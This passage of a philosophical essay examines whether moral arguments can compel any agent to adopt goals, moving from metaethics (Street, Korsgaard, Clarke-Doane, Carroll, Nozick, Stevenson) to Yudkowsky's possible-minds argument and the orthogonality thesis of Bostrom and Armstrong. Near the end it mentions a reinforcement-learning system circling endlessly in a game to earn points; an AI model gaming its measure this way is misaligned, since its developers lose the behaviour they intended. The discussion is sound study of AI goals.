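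Korsgaard would have to deny that a fully coherent Caligula is possible, since she thinks that anyone who values anything must value humanity on pain of incoherence. A realist can accept that he is possible and use him against Street. Surely nobody has a reason to torture people for fun, so a theory on which Caligula does must have something wrong with it. On the realist's view, Caligula's values are coherent but mistaken, just as a person's beliefs can be coherent but false.

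According to a reader's comment on a post by exapologist (2013), Street answers in part that we should set aside our intuitions about specifically moral reasons. When we say that Caligula has a reason to stop, we may mean only that morality condemns what he does. It wouldn't follow that he has most reason to stop, all things considered.

Street also asks why the realist is so confident about his own values. If Caligula can be fully coherent and hopelessly wrong, perhaps we are too. There are countless coherent sets of values, so the chance that ours match an independent truth might seem as small as that of winning a lottery. The realist can reply that we give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, and that nothing obliges us to think Caligula's values are as likely to be correct as ours. That seems right, but Caligula could defend his own values with the same reply.

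The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other philosophers sympathetic to Hume who are less willing to excuse Caligula. James Lenman thinks that communities rule out torture for fun by deliberating together over time, so he sees Caligula as a sign of political collapse rather than bad reflection. Dale Dorsey thinks that someone like Caligula is socially dysfunctional rather than incoherent, and undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings. These are good grounds for the rest of us to condemn Caligula and try to stop him, but he could agree that he is dysfunctional and go on enjoying himself.

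### Having a reason and caring about it

Suppose the realist is right and Caligula has a decisive reason to stop. Whether he would stop, or even want to, if he learned this is a separate question. Williams tied the two questions together by holding that an agent must be able to reach his reasons from what he already cares about. A realist who rejects this view has to answer them separately. Korsgaard asks realists what gives the fact that deception is wrong, if it is a fact, authority over someone who is about to deceive, and what would motivate him to act on it.

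Motivational internalists think that someone who judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation depends on what else the person wants. A woman who judges that she ought to visit her sick uncle will usually feel some inclination to go. Externalists say this is because she also cares about her uncle, or about doing the right thing. On their view, if she cared about neither, she could make the same judgement and feel no inclination to go.

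In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes two versions of internalism. On the strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Conditional internalism limits this claim to people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Many internalists also allow that other motives can outweigh this one, so the niece might feel some inclination to visit her uncle but still stay at home.

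The usual test case is the amoralist, who understands moral claims but doesn't care about them. One example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends wise moral advice, but has no inclination to follow it herself. (Psychopaths may be real examples.) An externalist can say that she knows what she ought to do and is indifferent to it. A conditional internalist can agree, and add that she isn't psychologically normal or isn't fully rational. A strong internalist has to say that she isn't really making moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or hasn't fully grasped the concept.

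Responding to the argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral, Dung argues that strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that moral knowledge will cause anyone to behave well. Even if we stop calling the professor's opinions moral judgements, she can still write her papers and still has no inclination to do what they recommend.

A defender of compelled goals can't simply assume conditional internalism, though it may look more promising. If the condition is being practically rational, the principle implies that an agent that saw what it morally ought to do and didn't care would be irrational, which is just what the defender needs to prove. Someone who thinks the professor is perfectly rational will see her as a counterexample.

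### How many philosophers accept both realism and internalism?

If moral realism and strong internalism are both true, moral knowledge seems to motivate every agent that has it, since realism implies that there are moral truths to know and strong internalism implies that knowing them motivates. Both views are fairly popular. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation and 45% towards externalism.

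These figures don't show how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from about 7%, the minimum for groups of 65% and 41%, to 41%, if every internalist is a realist. It would be about 27% if the answers to the two questions were unrelated. But Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests a lower figure. This wouldn't be surprising, because if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, it is harder to see why believing one should guarantee wanting anything. And many internalists accept only the conditional version, which wouldn't by itself give the professor any motivation.

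### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Even someone who knows every truth about what he ought to do, and is ready to act, may still have a question left. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, responds to a book in which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends realism about value. Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that there are such truths and that we know many of them. He denies that knowing them settles what to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

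1. Suppose that we really ought to kill one person to save five.
2. There is also a rival standard, "ought-twin", by which we ought-twin not to kill the one.
3. Someone could know both of these facts.
4. He would still have to decide whether to do what he ought to do or what he ought-twin to do.
5. It doesn't help to tell him that he ought to follow "ought", because he also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

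The name comes from Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about a planet whose moral words pick out different properties from ours. A visitor who had learned everything about both sets of properties could agree with his hosts about every fact, but they couldn't all get their way about whether to kill the one to save the five. Even if an expert on language told him what each word refers to, he still wouldn't know whether to kill the one. The same problem arises if we replace "ought" with "have most reason to" or "would be rational to". Matti Eklund had raised a similar problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), and he thinks Clarke-Doane's earlier work on this subject has effectively the same upshot as his own.

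An externalist might say that none of this is surprising, since people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane thinks the visitor's problem is that he doesn't know which standard to use, though he may have plenty of motivation.

Perhaps "ought" is the better guide because it picks out a more natural property, one that marks a real division in the world. Being made of gold is natural in this sense, unlike being made of either gold or cheese. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the members of one happen to like food that contains a certain element, so their word matches a real chemical division. Nobody would conclude that this community had better taste. If "natural" is instead a word of approval, it has an alternative too, "natural-twin", and the visitor has to choose between them.

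Someone could also deny that ought-twin properties exist. Williamson can't easily say this, because he thinks properties are plentiful. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to claim that very few properties exist but the normative ones are among them. And even if "ought" had no rival, the visitor could still ask whether to be guided by it. Clarke-Doane quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

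The most fundamental reply is that the question in step 4 doesn't exist, because knowing that one ought to do something is the same as having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means. If it describes a factual relation between the knowledge and the decision, then there is also a settling-twin relation, and the visitor can ask which of them to go by. If it means that the person has committed himself to acting, the regress stops, but then the commitment, not the knowledge, settled the question. Non-cognitivists can accept this, because they think that judging what one ought to do is forming an intention or something like it, not believing a fact. An intention can settle what to do because the visitor can't both kill the one and not kill him.

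A realist can accept much of this argument and keep his view of Caligula. Clarke-Doane grants that a person who follows ought-twin does what he really ought not to do, so Caligula may still be making a mistake. But proving this to him might not end his deliberation. He could agree that he ought to stop, but continue on the grounds that he ought-twin to.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to know what is good in order to decide what to do. A passer-by who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that he can help. He doesn't need to check that helping would be good. Williams said that a person who stops to check such things has "one thought too many". A passer-by who jumps in usually does it because he cares about the child. Someone else could know all the same facts, and know that he ought to help, but still walk on.

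## Can an argument compel an agent to adopt a goal, or only persuade it?

A passer-by agrees that he ought to save a drowning child, then walks on. He has accepted the conclusion of a moral argument without adopting the goal. Whether the argument compelled him depends on what "compel" means.

Suppose Graham is selling a car with faulty brakes and doesn't plan to mention them. His sister gives him this argument:

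1. Everyone ought to care about other people's lives for their own sake.
2. The woman buying the car is another person, and driving it could kill her.
3. So Graham ought to care, for her sake, that driving the car could kill her.

The argument would be universally persuasive if everyone who understood it changed their mind. It isn't, because Graham's friend Colin understands it fully and is unmoved.

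The argument would be conclusive if it showed that anyone who rejects it is mistaken. That depends on whether its first premise is true and whether we can show that it is, not on how Colin reacts. A realist like Parfit might say Colin has failed to see something, while a follower of Hume would say he lacks a sentiment most of us have.

Finally, the argument would persuade Graham if it changed his mind by starting from something he already accepts or cares about. Perhaps he thinks of himself as a decent man and has avoided thinking about who will drive the car. When his sister mentions that the buyer has two small children, he calls the buyer to tell her about the brakes, but the same remark would not move Colin.

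Persuasion of this kind often produces only an instrumental goal. If Graham's sister had warned him that he could go to prison, he would have wanted the buyer to be safe only to stay out of prison, and he would have stopped caring if he found another way to avoid the blame. To give him a terminal goal, she would have to get him to care about the buyer herself, perhaps by making him picture the buyer's life, much as thinking about homeless people changed Richardson's politician.

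### Agreement is not proof

Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, rejects universal agreement among experts as the test of a conclusive argument. On that test, an argument is "knockdown" if all the experts accept its conclusion because of its premises. Ballantyne objects that the experts might all be biased and accept an awful argument, or some of them might never have heard of a good one.

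He prefers a definition based on rationality, on which an argument is knockdown, roughly, if anyone who understood it would be strongly irrational to reject its conclusion. He adds a condition to deal with cases like Claire's. She fully understands an argument but has good reason to believe, wrongly, that she has just eaten peyote, which would stop her thinking clearly, so she can reasonably wait before accepting the conclusion.

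On this definition, a knockdown argument may leave many people unconvinced. Ballantyne quotes Peter van Inwagen's remark that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and know all the evidence that the Earth is round. Their refusal to accept that conclusion is a fault in them, not in the evidence.

Being irrational is also different from being wrong. Ballantyne suggests that nineteenth-century physicists had knockdown arguments for the existence of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. There is no ether, so a physicist who denied that it existed on a whim would have been irrational but right. Conversely, if strangers' lives matter, Colin is wrong not to care about them, but Parfit allowed that a man with no concern for others might not be irrational.

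### Achilles and the Tortoise

Even someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument may not draw its conclusion. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, published a dialogue about this in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of a proof by Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
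- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise says that he accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. The conversation then goes as follows:

1. Achilles asks him to accept C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook.
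2. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this depends on another claim, D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D as well, once Achilles has written it down.
3. Achilles announces triumphantly that logic will now take the Tortoise "by the throat". The Tortoise asks him to write down E, which states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

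Months later, Achilles and the Tortoise are still there. The notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

Achilles mistakenly treats the step from the premises to Z as another premise for the Tortoise to accept. Each new "if" statement makes the list of premises longer, but Achilles needs the Tortoise to move from the list to the conclusion. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson, that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. But the Tortoise could agree to a rule and still not follow it. The philosopher Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is learning to do something, not just learning which statements follow from which.

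The dialogue doesn't cast doubt on Euclid. A and B entail Z whether or not the Tortoise ever accepts it, and once he has accepted C he has no excuse for refusing. The argument is conclusive but fails to persuade him. (It also failed to interest logicians at first. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, although a paradox he had published a year earlier drew responses immediately.)

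Graham could behave like the Tortoise and accept both of his sister's premises without concluding anything. He would more likely accept the conclusion and still not care. Simon Blackburn discussed a similar problem about action in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995). If Graham agrees that he ought to care about the buyer but doesn't, it won't help to add that he ought to care about what he ought to care about, because he can agree with that too without caring.

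### Nozick on forcing people to believe things

Schmidtz's *Robert Nozick* (2002) quotes a passage from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) in which Nozick describes a philosophical argument as an attempt to make someone believe something whether he wants to or not, as Achilles tried and failed to do. The penalty for refusing is weak, because a man who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily keep his old belief. Nozick suggests that philosophers may need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who refuses to accept the conclusion.

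Nozick imagined an argument so powerful that anyone who rejected its conclusion would die. Everyone left alive would accept the conclusion, but the same method would work equally well for the conclusion that the Earth is flat. So the power to force belief doesn't make an argument good. Nozick himself said he would rather write a book that readers could follow as far as they were ready to go, without expecting or trying to convince everybody.

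Nozick applied the same thought to ethics. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) quotes his example of a man who steals and kills for his own benefit. Suppose we prove to the man that something he believes, X, commits him to behaving morally. He must then give up at least one of three things: behaving immorally, believing X, or being consistent about this matter. The man says he would give up being consistent if he had to choose.

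Philosophical Disquisitions takes this to show that arguments like Gewirth's are missing the premise that the agent is committed to being consistent. But Carroll's dialogue gives reason to doubt this. If accepting X commits the man to behaving morally, and he accepts X, then he is committed to behaving morally without any further premise. Adding one would be like adding C to Achilles' notebook. The man lacks a desire to be consistent, and agreeing to the extra premise wouldn't give him one.

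Most people are less willing to contradict themselves than Nozick's man is. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that a person accused of behaving badly would usually find some justification, perhaps that the behavior served a higher good. That would indicate that people care about consistency. But caring about consistency also makes them harder to persuade, because someone who wants to be consistent and to keep stealing has a motive to give up X.

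People are also often inconsistent without knowing what to do about it. Most of us believe that some of our beliefs are false, since we know we make mistakes, but we also believe each one of our beliefs. Nozick's man might say that he lives with one inconsistency already and can live with another. The two cases differ, since in the second he knows exactly which beliefs and actions conflict and could change them. But this gives him a reason to change them only if he minds the conflict, or if there is a reason to be consistent whether he minds or not.

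Nozick's own answer to the immoral man is that immorality makes the man's life less valuable, even if he never notices. Nozick thinks that things are valuable largely because they unify diverse elements, as a great painting or a good scientific theory does, and that people who disregard what is valuable cut themselves off from it. If he is right, the man is mistaken to think that his crimes do him no harm. But the man may not care about this harm. Nozick accepts this, and says that "not all penalties are felt".

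### Wittgenstein's absolute judge

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that an argument that forced a goal on everyone would have to describe something that couldn't exist. *Lecture on Ethics* (Wittgenstein, 1965), the text of a talk he gave in 1929, compares two conversations. In the first, somebody tells him that he plays tennis badly, and he replies that he knows but doesn't want to play any better. The other person can only say, "That's all right then." In the second, he has told an outrageous lie, and somebody tells him that he is behaving like a beast. If he replies that he knows but doesn't want to behave any better, the other person will say that he ought to want to.

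Wittgenstein calls the judgement about tennis relative, because it just means that he falls short of a certain standard. Similarly, "this is the right road to Grantchester" means that the road will get you there soonest. Such judgements are statements of fact, and anyone who doesn't want to go to Grantchester can ignore the one about the road. The judgement about the lie is absolute, since it is supposed to apply to him whatever he wants.

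He then describes an absolutely right road as one that everyone who saw it would necessarily have to take, or be ashamed of not taking. Likewise, an absolutely good state of affairs would be one that everyone, regardless of their tastes, would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about. Wittgenstein calls such a state of affairs a "chimera" and says that no state of affairs has "the coercive power of an absolute judge". Even a book containing every fact in the world, including every fact about what people feel, would describe a murder in the same way as it described a falling stone.

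This is a good argument against the absolutely right road as he describes it, since Colin could look at any road without feeling that he had to take it. But the description combines the prediction that everybody would go that way or feel ashamed with the claim that everybody ought to go that way. The critic of the lie meant the second kind of claim by "you ought to want to behave better". A realist can agree that nothing could make everyone ashamed and still say that some people ought to be.

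Wittgenstein would reject this too. He claims that no fact implies an absolute judgement, which is a strong version of the is-ought gap, and that attempts to state such judgements always end in nonsense. According to Backström (2017), in *From nonsense to openness*, he thinks that attempts to justify our moral responses with reasons end in nonsense too. But he said that ethics came from a tendency in the human mind which he deeply respected and would never ridicule. So on his view, the liar's critic still has something to say but can't prove it.

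### Disagreements that facts don't settle

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a fuller account of how people argue about ethics without proofs. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he argued that scientific method alone can't establish whether something is good, because ethical disagreements usually involve two kinds of disagreement at once.

People disagree in belief when they think different things are true, and in attitude when one favors something the other opposes. Suppose Graham wants to sell his car and thinks the brakes are fine, but his sister thinks they are about to fail. A mechanic can settle this disagreement in belief. If Graham already wanted to avoid hurting anyone, the mechanic's report may also settle whether he should sell the car. But if he accepts that the brakes are failing and still wants to sell the car without telling the buyer, and his sister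 objects, they disagree only in attitude.

A summary of Stevenson's view by Oxford University Press gives two reasons why he thought attitudes were more important in ethics than beliefs. First, attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. Graham and his sister could also disagree about the age of the car's radio, but that would be irrelevant to their argument because neither of them cares about it. Second, the argument ends when their attitudes agree, even if some of their beliefs still differ.

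Science can't always bring people to agree about what to do. Stevenson imagined two people arguing about whether the government should give money to the unemployed, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold. They might agree about every consequence of the payments and still disagree about whether to make them. One of them could then try to change the other's attitude with a moving description, a metaphor or tone of voice. Stevenson called this persuasion and classed it as a non-rational method.

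That is narrower than persuasion as defined here, which also includes giving someone reasons based on what he already cares about. Graham's sister could reason with him by showing that selling the car conflicts with his wish to be honest, or she could call him a murderer and burst into tears. Either might work, and much depends on whether both methods have a place in ethics.

### Yudkowsky's argument about possible minds

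Stevenson's cold man is human, but Yudkowsky considers all possible minds in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* and concludes that no argument on any subject would persuade every one of them.

He begins with every mind that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications. Each is a chance for the claim that all of these minds accept a given argument to be false, and for the claim that at least one rejects it to be true.

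The number of possible minds proves very little by itself. Infinitely many whole numbers end in 0, and all of them are divisible by 5. A large number of cases makes an exception likely only if nothing rules one out. Someone who thinks that the nature of a mind guarantees that it will accept some argument can therefore accept that there are very many possible minds.

Yudkowsky also argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. Accepting an argument is a physical event, so suppose that in one mind it consists of a transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment. We could build a second mind just like it, except that at that moment a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. This mind doesn't accept the argument, because nothing built into it stops the grey man. More generally, for any physical system that responds to an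 argument in one way, there could be another that responds differently.

Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments. There is no ghost in the mind that can inspect its workings and overrule them when it hears a good enough argument, but he thinks people imagine one, which makes his conclusion hard for them to accept. Removing all of a mind's assumptions and habits of inference, he says, would leave a rock, not a perfectly open-minded listener. The Tortoise has a milder form of the same problem, because someone with no tendency to draw conclusions can't acquire one by hearing more premises.

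Some commenters on the essay doubted that all of these systems are minds. One imagined a computer copy of himself, connected to a device that resets him whenever it hears someone ask whether the sky is blue. He would call the copy a mind but wouldn't count the device as part of it. We could also treat the grey man as outside the mind. But a mind doesn't need a separate device to resist a moral argument. Agent 2, which wants only paperclips and has no trapdoor, could follow every step that Graham's sister takes, reject her first premise and go back to work, with every part of it working as usual.

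### Did anyone think an argument could persuade every mind?

Another reader asked who had ever believed in universally persuasive arguments, given that we meet irrational people every day. He thought the serious view was that some arguments would persuade any sufficiently rational mind. This is closer to what philosophers have claimed. Kant knew that there were scoundrels, and Gewirth said that people who reject his principle contradict themselves, but not that pointing this out would change their minds.

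As an example of the view he was attacking, Yudkowsky mentions the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a science fiction book to a morality that was supposed to persuade any artificial mind. A third reader replied that few people would claim their arguments should convince everyone, but most argue as if they should.

But Yudkowsky's argument has little force against Kant or Gewirth. A valid proof is still valid if it persuades none of its listeners. Similarly, the existence of a mind that rejects Gewirth's principle is not evidence against the principle, because Gewirth claims that such a mind has made a mistake. We have to examine the steps of his argument to find out whether he is right.

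The reader's version also needs a definition of "sufficiently rational". If a mind counts as rational only if it accepts sound moral arguments, then sound moral arguments persuade every rational mind by definition, and we learn nothing about agent 2. If being rational means reasoning validly, learning from evidence and choosing effective means, the claim is substantial, but agent 2 seems to be a counterexample unless someone can find a contradiction in what it thinks or does.

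### The comparison with mathematics and science

Yudkowsky's argument applies beyond ethics. A mind that could reject any argument could reject the proof that there are infinitely many primes, or the evidence that the Earth is billions of years old, just as Carroll's Tortoise rejects a step in geometry.

Yudkowsky gives a scientific example. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and each works out the probability that the next ball will be red. One of them uses a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds 1 to the number of red balls and 2 to the total, and gets

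(4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7.

The other mind gets 2/7. Suppose it was certain from the beginning that the barrel held six red balls and six white ones, and that nobody was putting drawn balls back. Seven balls are left and two of them are red, so its calculation is correct. Both minds have followed Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but they started from different assumptions about the barrel.

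If morality were subjective because some minds would never accept it, mathematics and science would be subjective too. There is a fact about how many red balls are in the barrel, and about how old the Earth is, even if no evidence could persuade some possible mind of it.

This removes one objection to moral realism, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that moral realism is true. Some minds would also never accept that liquorice is delicious, and this doesn't show that there is an objective truth about how liquorice tastes. To know whether ethics is more like geology or more like taste in liquorice, we need to look at something other than whether some minds would never accept its claims.

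The barrel and the buyer of Graham's car seem to differ in two important ways. First, more evidence would usually lead the two minds to agree about the barrel. If a seventh red ball came out, the second mind would have to admit that its assumption was wrong. Evidence can't correct every mind. One that is certain each ball had a one in four chance of being red, independently of the others, would give the next ball the same chance however many red balls it saw. But minds that don't rule out the truth at the start tend to agree in the end. Agents 1 and 2, however, could watch the same events forever, come to agree about all of them, and still want a cure and paperclips respectively.

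Second, a mind that reasons badly about facts will usually have trouble getting what it wants. If agent 2 thought its machines were less likely to work the more often they had worked before, it would make very few paperclips. So its own goal gives it a reason to correct its reasoning. But its indifference to strangers doesn't interfere with making paperclips.

A realist can answer that these differences affect how easily we can persuade someone, not whether he is wrong. A man might believe that the Earth is six thousand years old, run a successful bakery and never suffer for his mistake. His case does show that a belief can be false without harming the person who holds it. But the baker is trying to believe what is true, so his belief is like the detective's list, which is wrong if it doesn't match what is in the basket. To say that agent 2 is wrong in the same way, the realist has to show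 that there is something its terminal goal ought to match, and the comparison with mathematics doesn't show this.

### If ethics has only persuasion

In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) describes why many philosophers after the Second World War could not believe that no moral argument is conclusive and that persuasion is the only way to change people's terminal goals. The emotivists, including Stevenson, held that basic moral judgements express desires or attitudes, which are neither true nor false. It seemed to follow that people who disagreed about basic principles could only try to influence each other by non-rational means, which Smith, borrowing a phrase, calls "goading, not guiding". The Nazis had been very good at goading people, and it seemed too generous to them to say that their disagreement with the Allies was a difference in desires, which propaganda could affect but to which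 truth was irrelevant.

R. M. Hare and John Rawls tried to give reason a larger role in ethics than the emotivists had. According to New World Encyclopedia, Hare wanted to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" that he thought Stevenson encouraged. He agreed with the emotivists that basic moral judgements aren't true or false, but he held that anyone who makes one must be willing to apply it to everyone, including himself. A Nazi who thinks Jews should be killed can therefore be asked whether he would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. Most would say no, which is inconsistent with their judgement, but Hare admitted that a fanatic could say yes.

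Rawls proposed that we test moral principles against our judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever we are less confident about until they all fit together. Smith objects that people who start out confident in monstrous judgements could still hold them at the end. So both methods depend on what the listener already accepts, and neither is guaranteed to persuade a committed Nazi. But both are reasoning rather than propaganda, so even without conclusive arguments we have more than emotional appeals and slogans.

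We could also still oppose people we can't persuade. It took armies to defeat the Nazis, and a proof that they were mistaken wouldn't have stopped them. Graham's sister can warn the buyer about the brakes even if she can't refute Colin.

She could no longer justifiably say that Colin is mistaken about what to care about, unless she meant only that she disapproves. She could still distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion, and refuse to lie to Graham even if a lie would save the buyer more reliably than the truth. But honesty would be another of her own commitments, so she couldn't say that a propagandist who didn't share it had overlooked a reason.

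People who aren't arguing with anyone would lose something too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson thought a moral problem could be one person's uncertainty about what to think, as well as a disagreement between people. He treated deliberation about such personal problems as persuading oneself. Allan, who defends a version of emotivism, finds that part of Stevenson's account inadequate.

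The view that ethics has only persuasion does seem to leave something out. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. If she only wanted to end her uncertainty, she could take a pill that would make her content with either choice. She would refuse it, because she is trying to find out what to do and the pill wouldn't tell her. An emotivist can explain some of this by saying that she cares about her father, whom the pill wouldn't help, and that she may worry she would change her mind if she thought for longer or knew him better. But she may also worry that her values are wrong in a way that no amount of thought would reveal, and if ethics has only persuasion, there is nothing for that worry to be about.

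## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any terminal goal?

An agent that no argument could persuade might still adopt better goals if it became more intelligent. But Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even an agent much cleverer than any human could want only paperclips, as Agent 2 does. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, he thinks there could be a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimal places of pi forever.

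### What the thesis allows and excludes

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit, for example, thought a man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that such a man could still be excellent at planning. So the thesis doesn't imply that every terminal goal is rational, or that no goal is better than another.

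The thesis doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as a skill that can serve any goal, because two things can differ by definition and still not vary independently. Height and weight are different properties, for example, but nobody could be two metres tall and weigh one kilogram. Similarly, someone could accept Bostrom's definition and still think that no agent could become very good at planning without coming to care about other people.

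The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The same goes for an agent that wanted to impress people who wanted it to be stupid. Other goals are too complicated. An agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was would never get much done. Bostrom adds that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

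Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Counting sand and making paperclips both qualify, as do some goals that nobody could achieve. For example, Armstrong thinks an agent could want to disprove a basic rule of classical logic and would look for a contradiction in it.

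"In principle" means these combinations are logically possible. It doesn't mean they are all equally likely, or that anyone could easily build an agent with a goal of their choice. Armstrong's version is about which agents could exist, not how agents change. A brilliant agent that wanted only paperclips could exist even if every less intelligent agent with that goal lost it as it became more intelligent.

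### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

The thesis is easier to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On his view, even if Agent 2 learned everything there is to know, its new beliefs wouldn't give it a new goal without an existing desire. But many philosophers think Hume was wrong. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that suffering is bad, and perhaps nobody can believe that without wanting to prevent suffering.

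Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive this in three ways. One is that the agent might have another desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs make it want. Agent 2 might have some desire to help a stranger, but want paperclips so much more that it never helps. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes that he relies heavily on the possibility of final goals that are both overwhelming and stable.

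This reply defends less than it seems to. If agent 2 wanted to help the stranger for the stranger's sake, it would have a second terminal goal, even if it never acted on that goal. So if intelligent agents couldn't avoid having some motivating beliefs, such an agent could still do nothing but make paperclips, but it would have to want something else as well. This extra goal would hardly matter to anyone in the agent's way, but it bears on whether intelligence brings any terminal goal with it.

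Bostrom's second suggestion avoids this problem. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an arbitrarily intelligent agent might never acquire them. It could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral facts fully.

Bostrom's third suggestion is that a system might plan brilliantly without having anything much like our beliefs and desires. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of the same book, finds this hard to imagine, partly because it isn't clear what would count as like a belief or a desire. Leffler's Saturnians, whose mental states both represent the world and move them to respond to it, may come close to an example. But Bostrom needs only one of his three suggestions to work, and the second seems the most promising.

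### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

We could give the agent in Yudkowsky's penicillin example different utilities without changing how it calculates. Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivially true for agents built like this. He also mentions AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but the model works the same way for any reward.

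People aren't built like this, and neither are many artificial systems, so Armstrong needs another argument for them. He asks what would follow if the thesis were false. There would have to be some goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. Suppose the goal is making paperclips. Then all of these would be true:

- No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world would have the goal of making paperclips.
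- A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources, who wanted paperclips, would fail if it tried to design such an algorithm.
- A human society would also fail, even if it was highly motivated and had a million years to try.
- No training and no evolutionary pressure could produce an intelligent agent with this goal.
- A rich human society that was highly motivated to make paperclips couldn't do it.

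Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinary, and the last is the hardest to believe. If a powerful alien threatened to destroy the Earth unless we covered the Sahara in paperclips, we would probably make substantial progress towards doing it.

But we would be making paperclips only to stay alive, so the example shows that intelligent agents can pursue paperclips as a means, which nobody doubts. Armstrong responds by putting the person making the threat and the person obeying it into one machine. One part checks whether the number of paperclips is going up, and punishes the rest if it isn't. He counts this as a machine with the goal of making paperclips because he defines goals loosely, by whether a system brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, the case is less clear, because the part that does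 the thinking may want only to avoid punishment.

His example of an oracle is better. An oracle here is a machine that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone built a factory in a certain place. We could connect it to an agent of ordinary intelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake. The agent would ask which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, then choose that one. Together they would form a system that plans extremely well and has paperclips as its goal.

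A critic could object that this is a mediocre agent with a brilliant adviser rather than a single brilliant agent. But any highly intelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, whatever it wants. The critic would have to explain why this ability could be part of an agent that wants to cure diseases but not one that wants to make paperclips.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in existing machines. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to score as high as possible on a measure the engineers choose. They can train a system to be very good at maximising almost any measure, including a pointless one. For instance, a system playing a video game may go round in circles indefinitely if that earns points. Dung counts the measure as the system's final goal because he defines goals modestly, as patterns in behaviour. He leaves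 open whether engineers could use as wide a range of measures to train a system that was good at almost everything, and whether the same is true of systems trained in other ways.

### Is Armstrong's opponent too extreme?

Armstrong distinguishes two ways of rejecting the thesis for machines that humans might build. Incompleteness is the claim that large categories of goals would be impossible for any superintelligence we designed. (A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field.) Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence we designed would end up with one of a small set of goals.

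Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely because designers would try to prevent it. Suppose a company wants a machine that maximises its profits, and knows that very intelligent machines tend to start caring about justice. The company would try everything it could to prevent this, and convergence implies that every attempt would fail. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, even though incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis.

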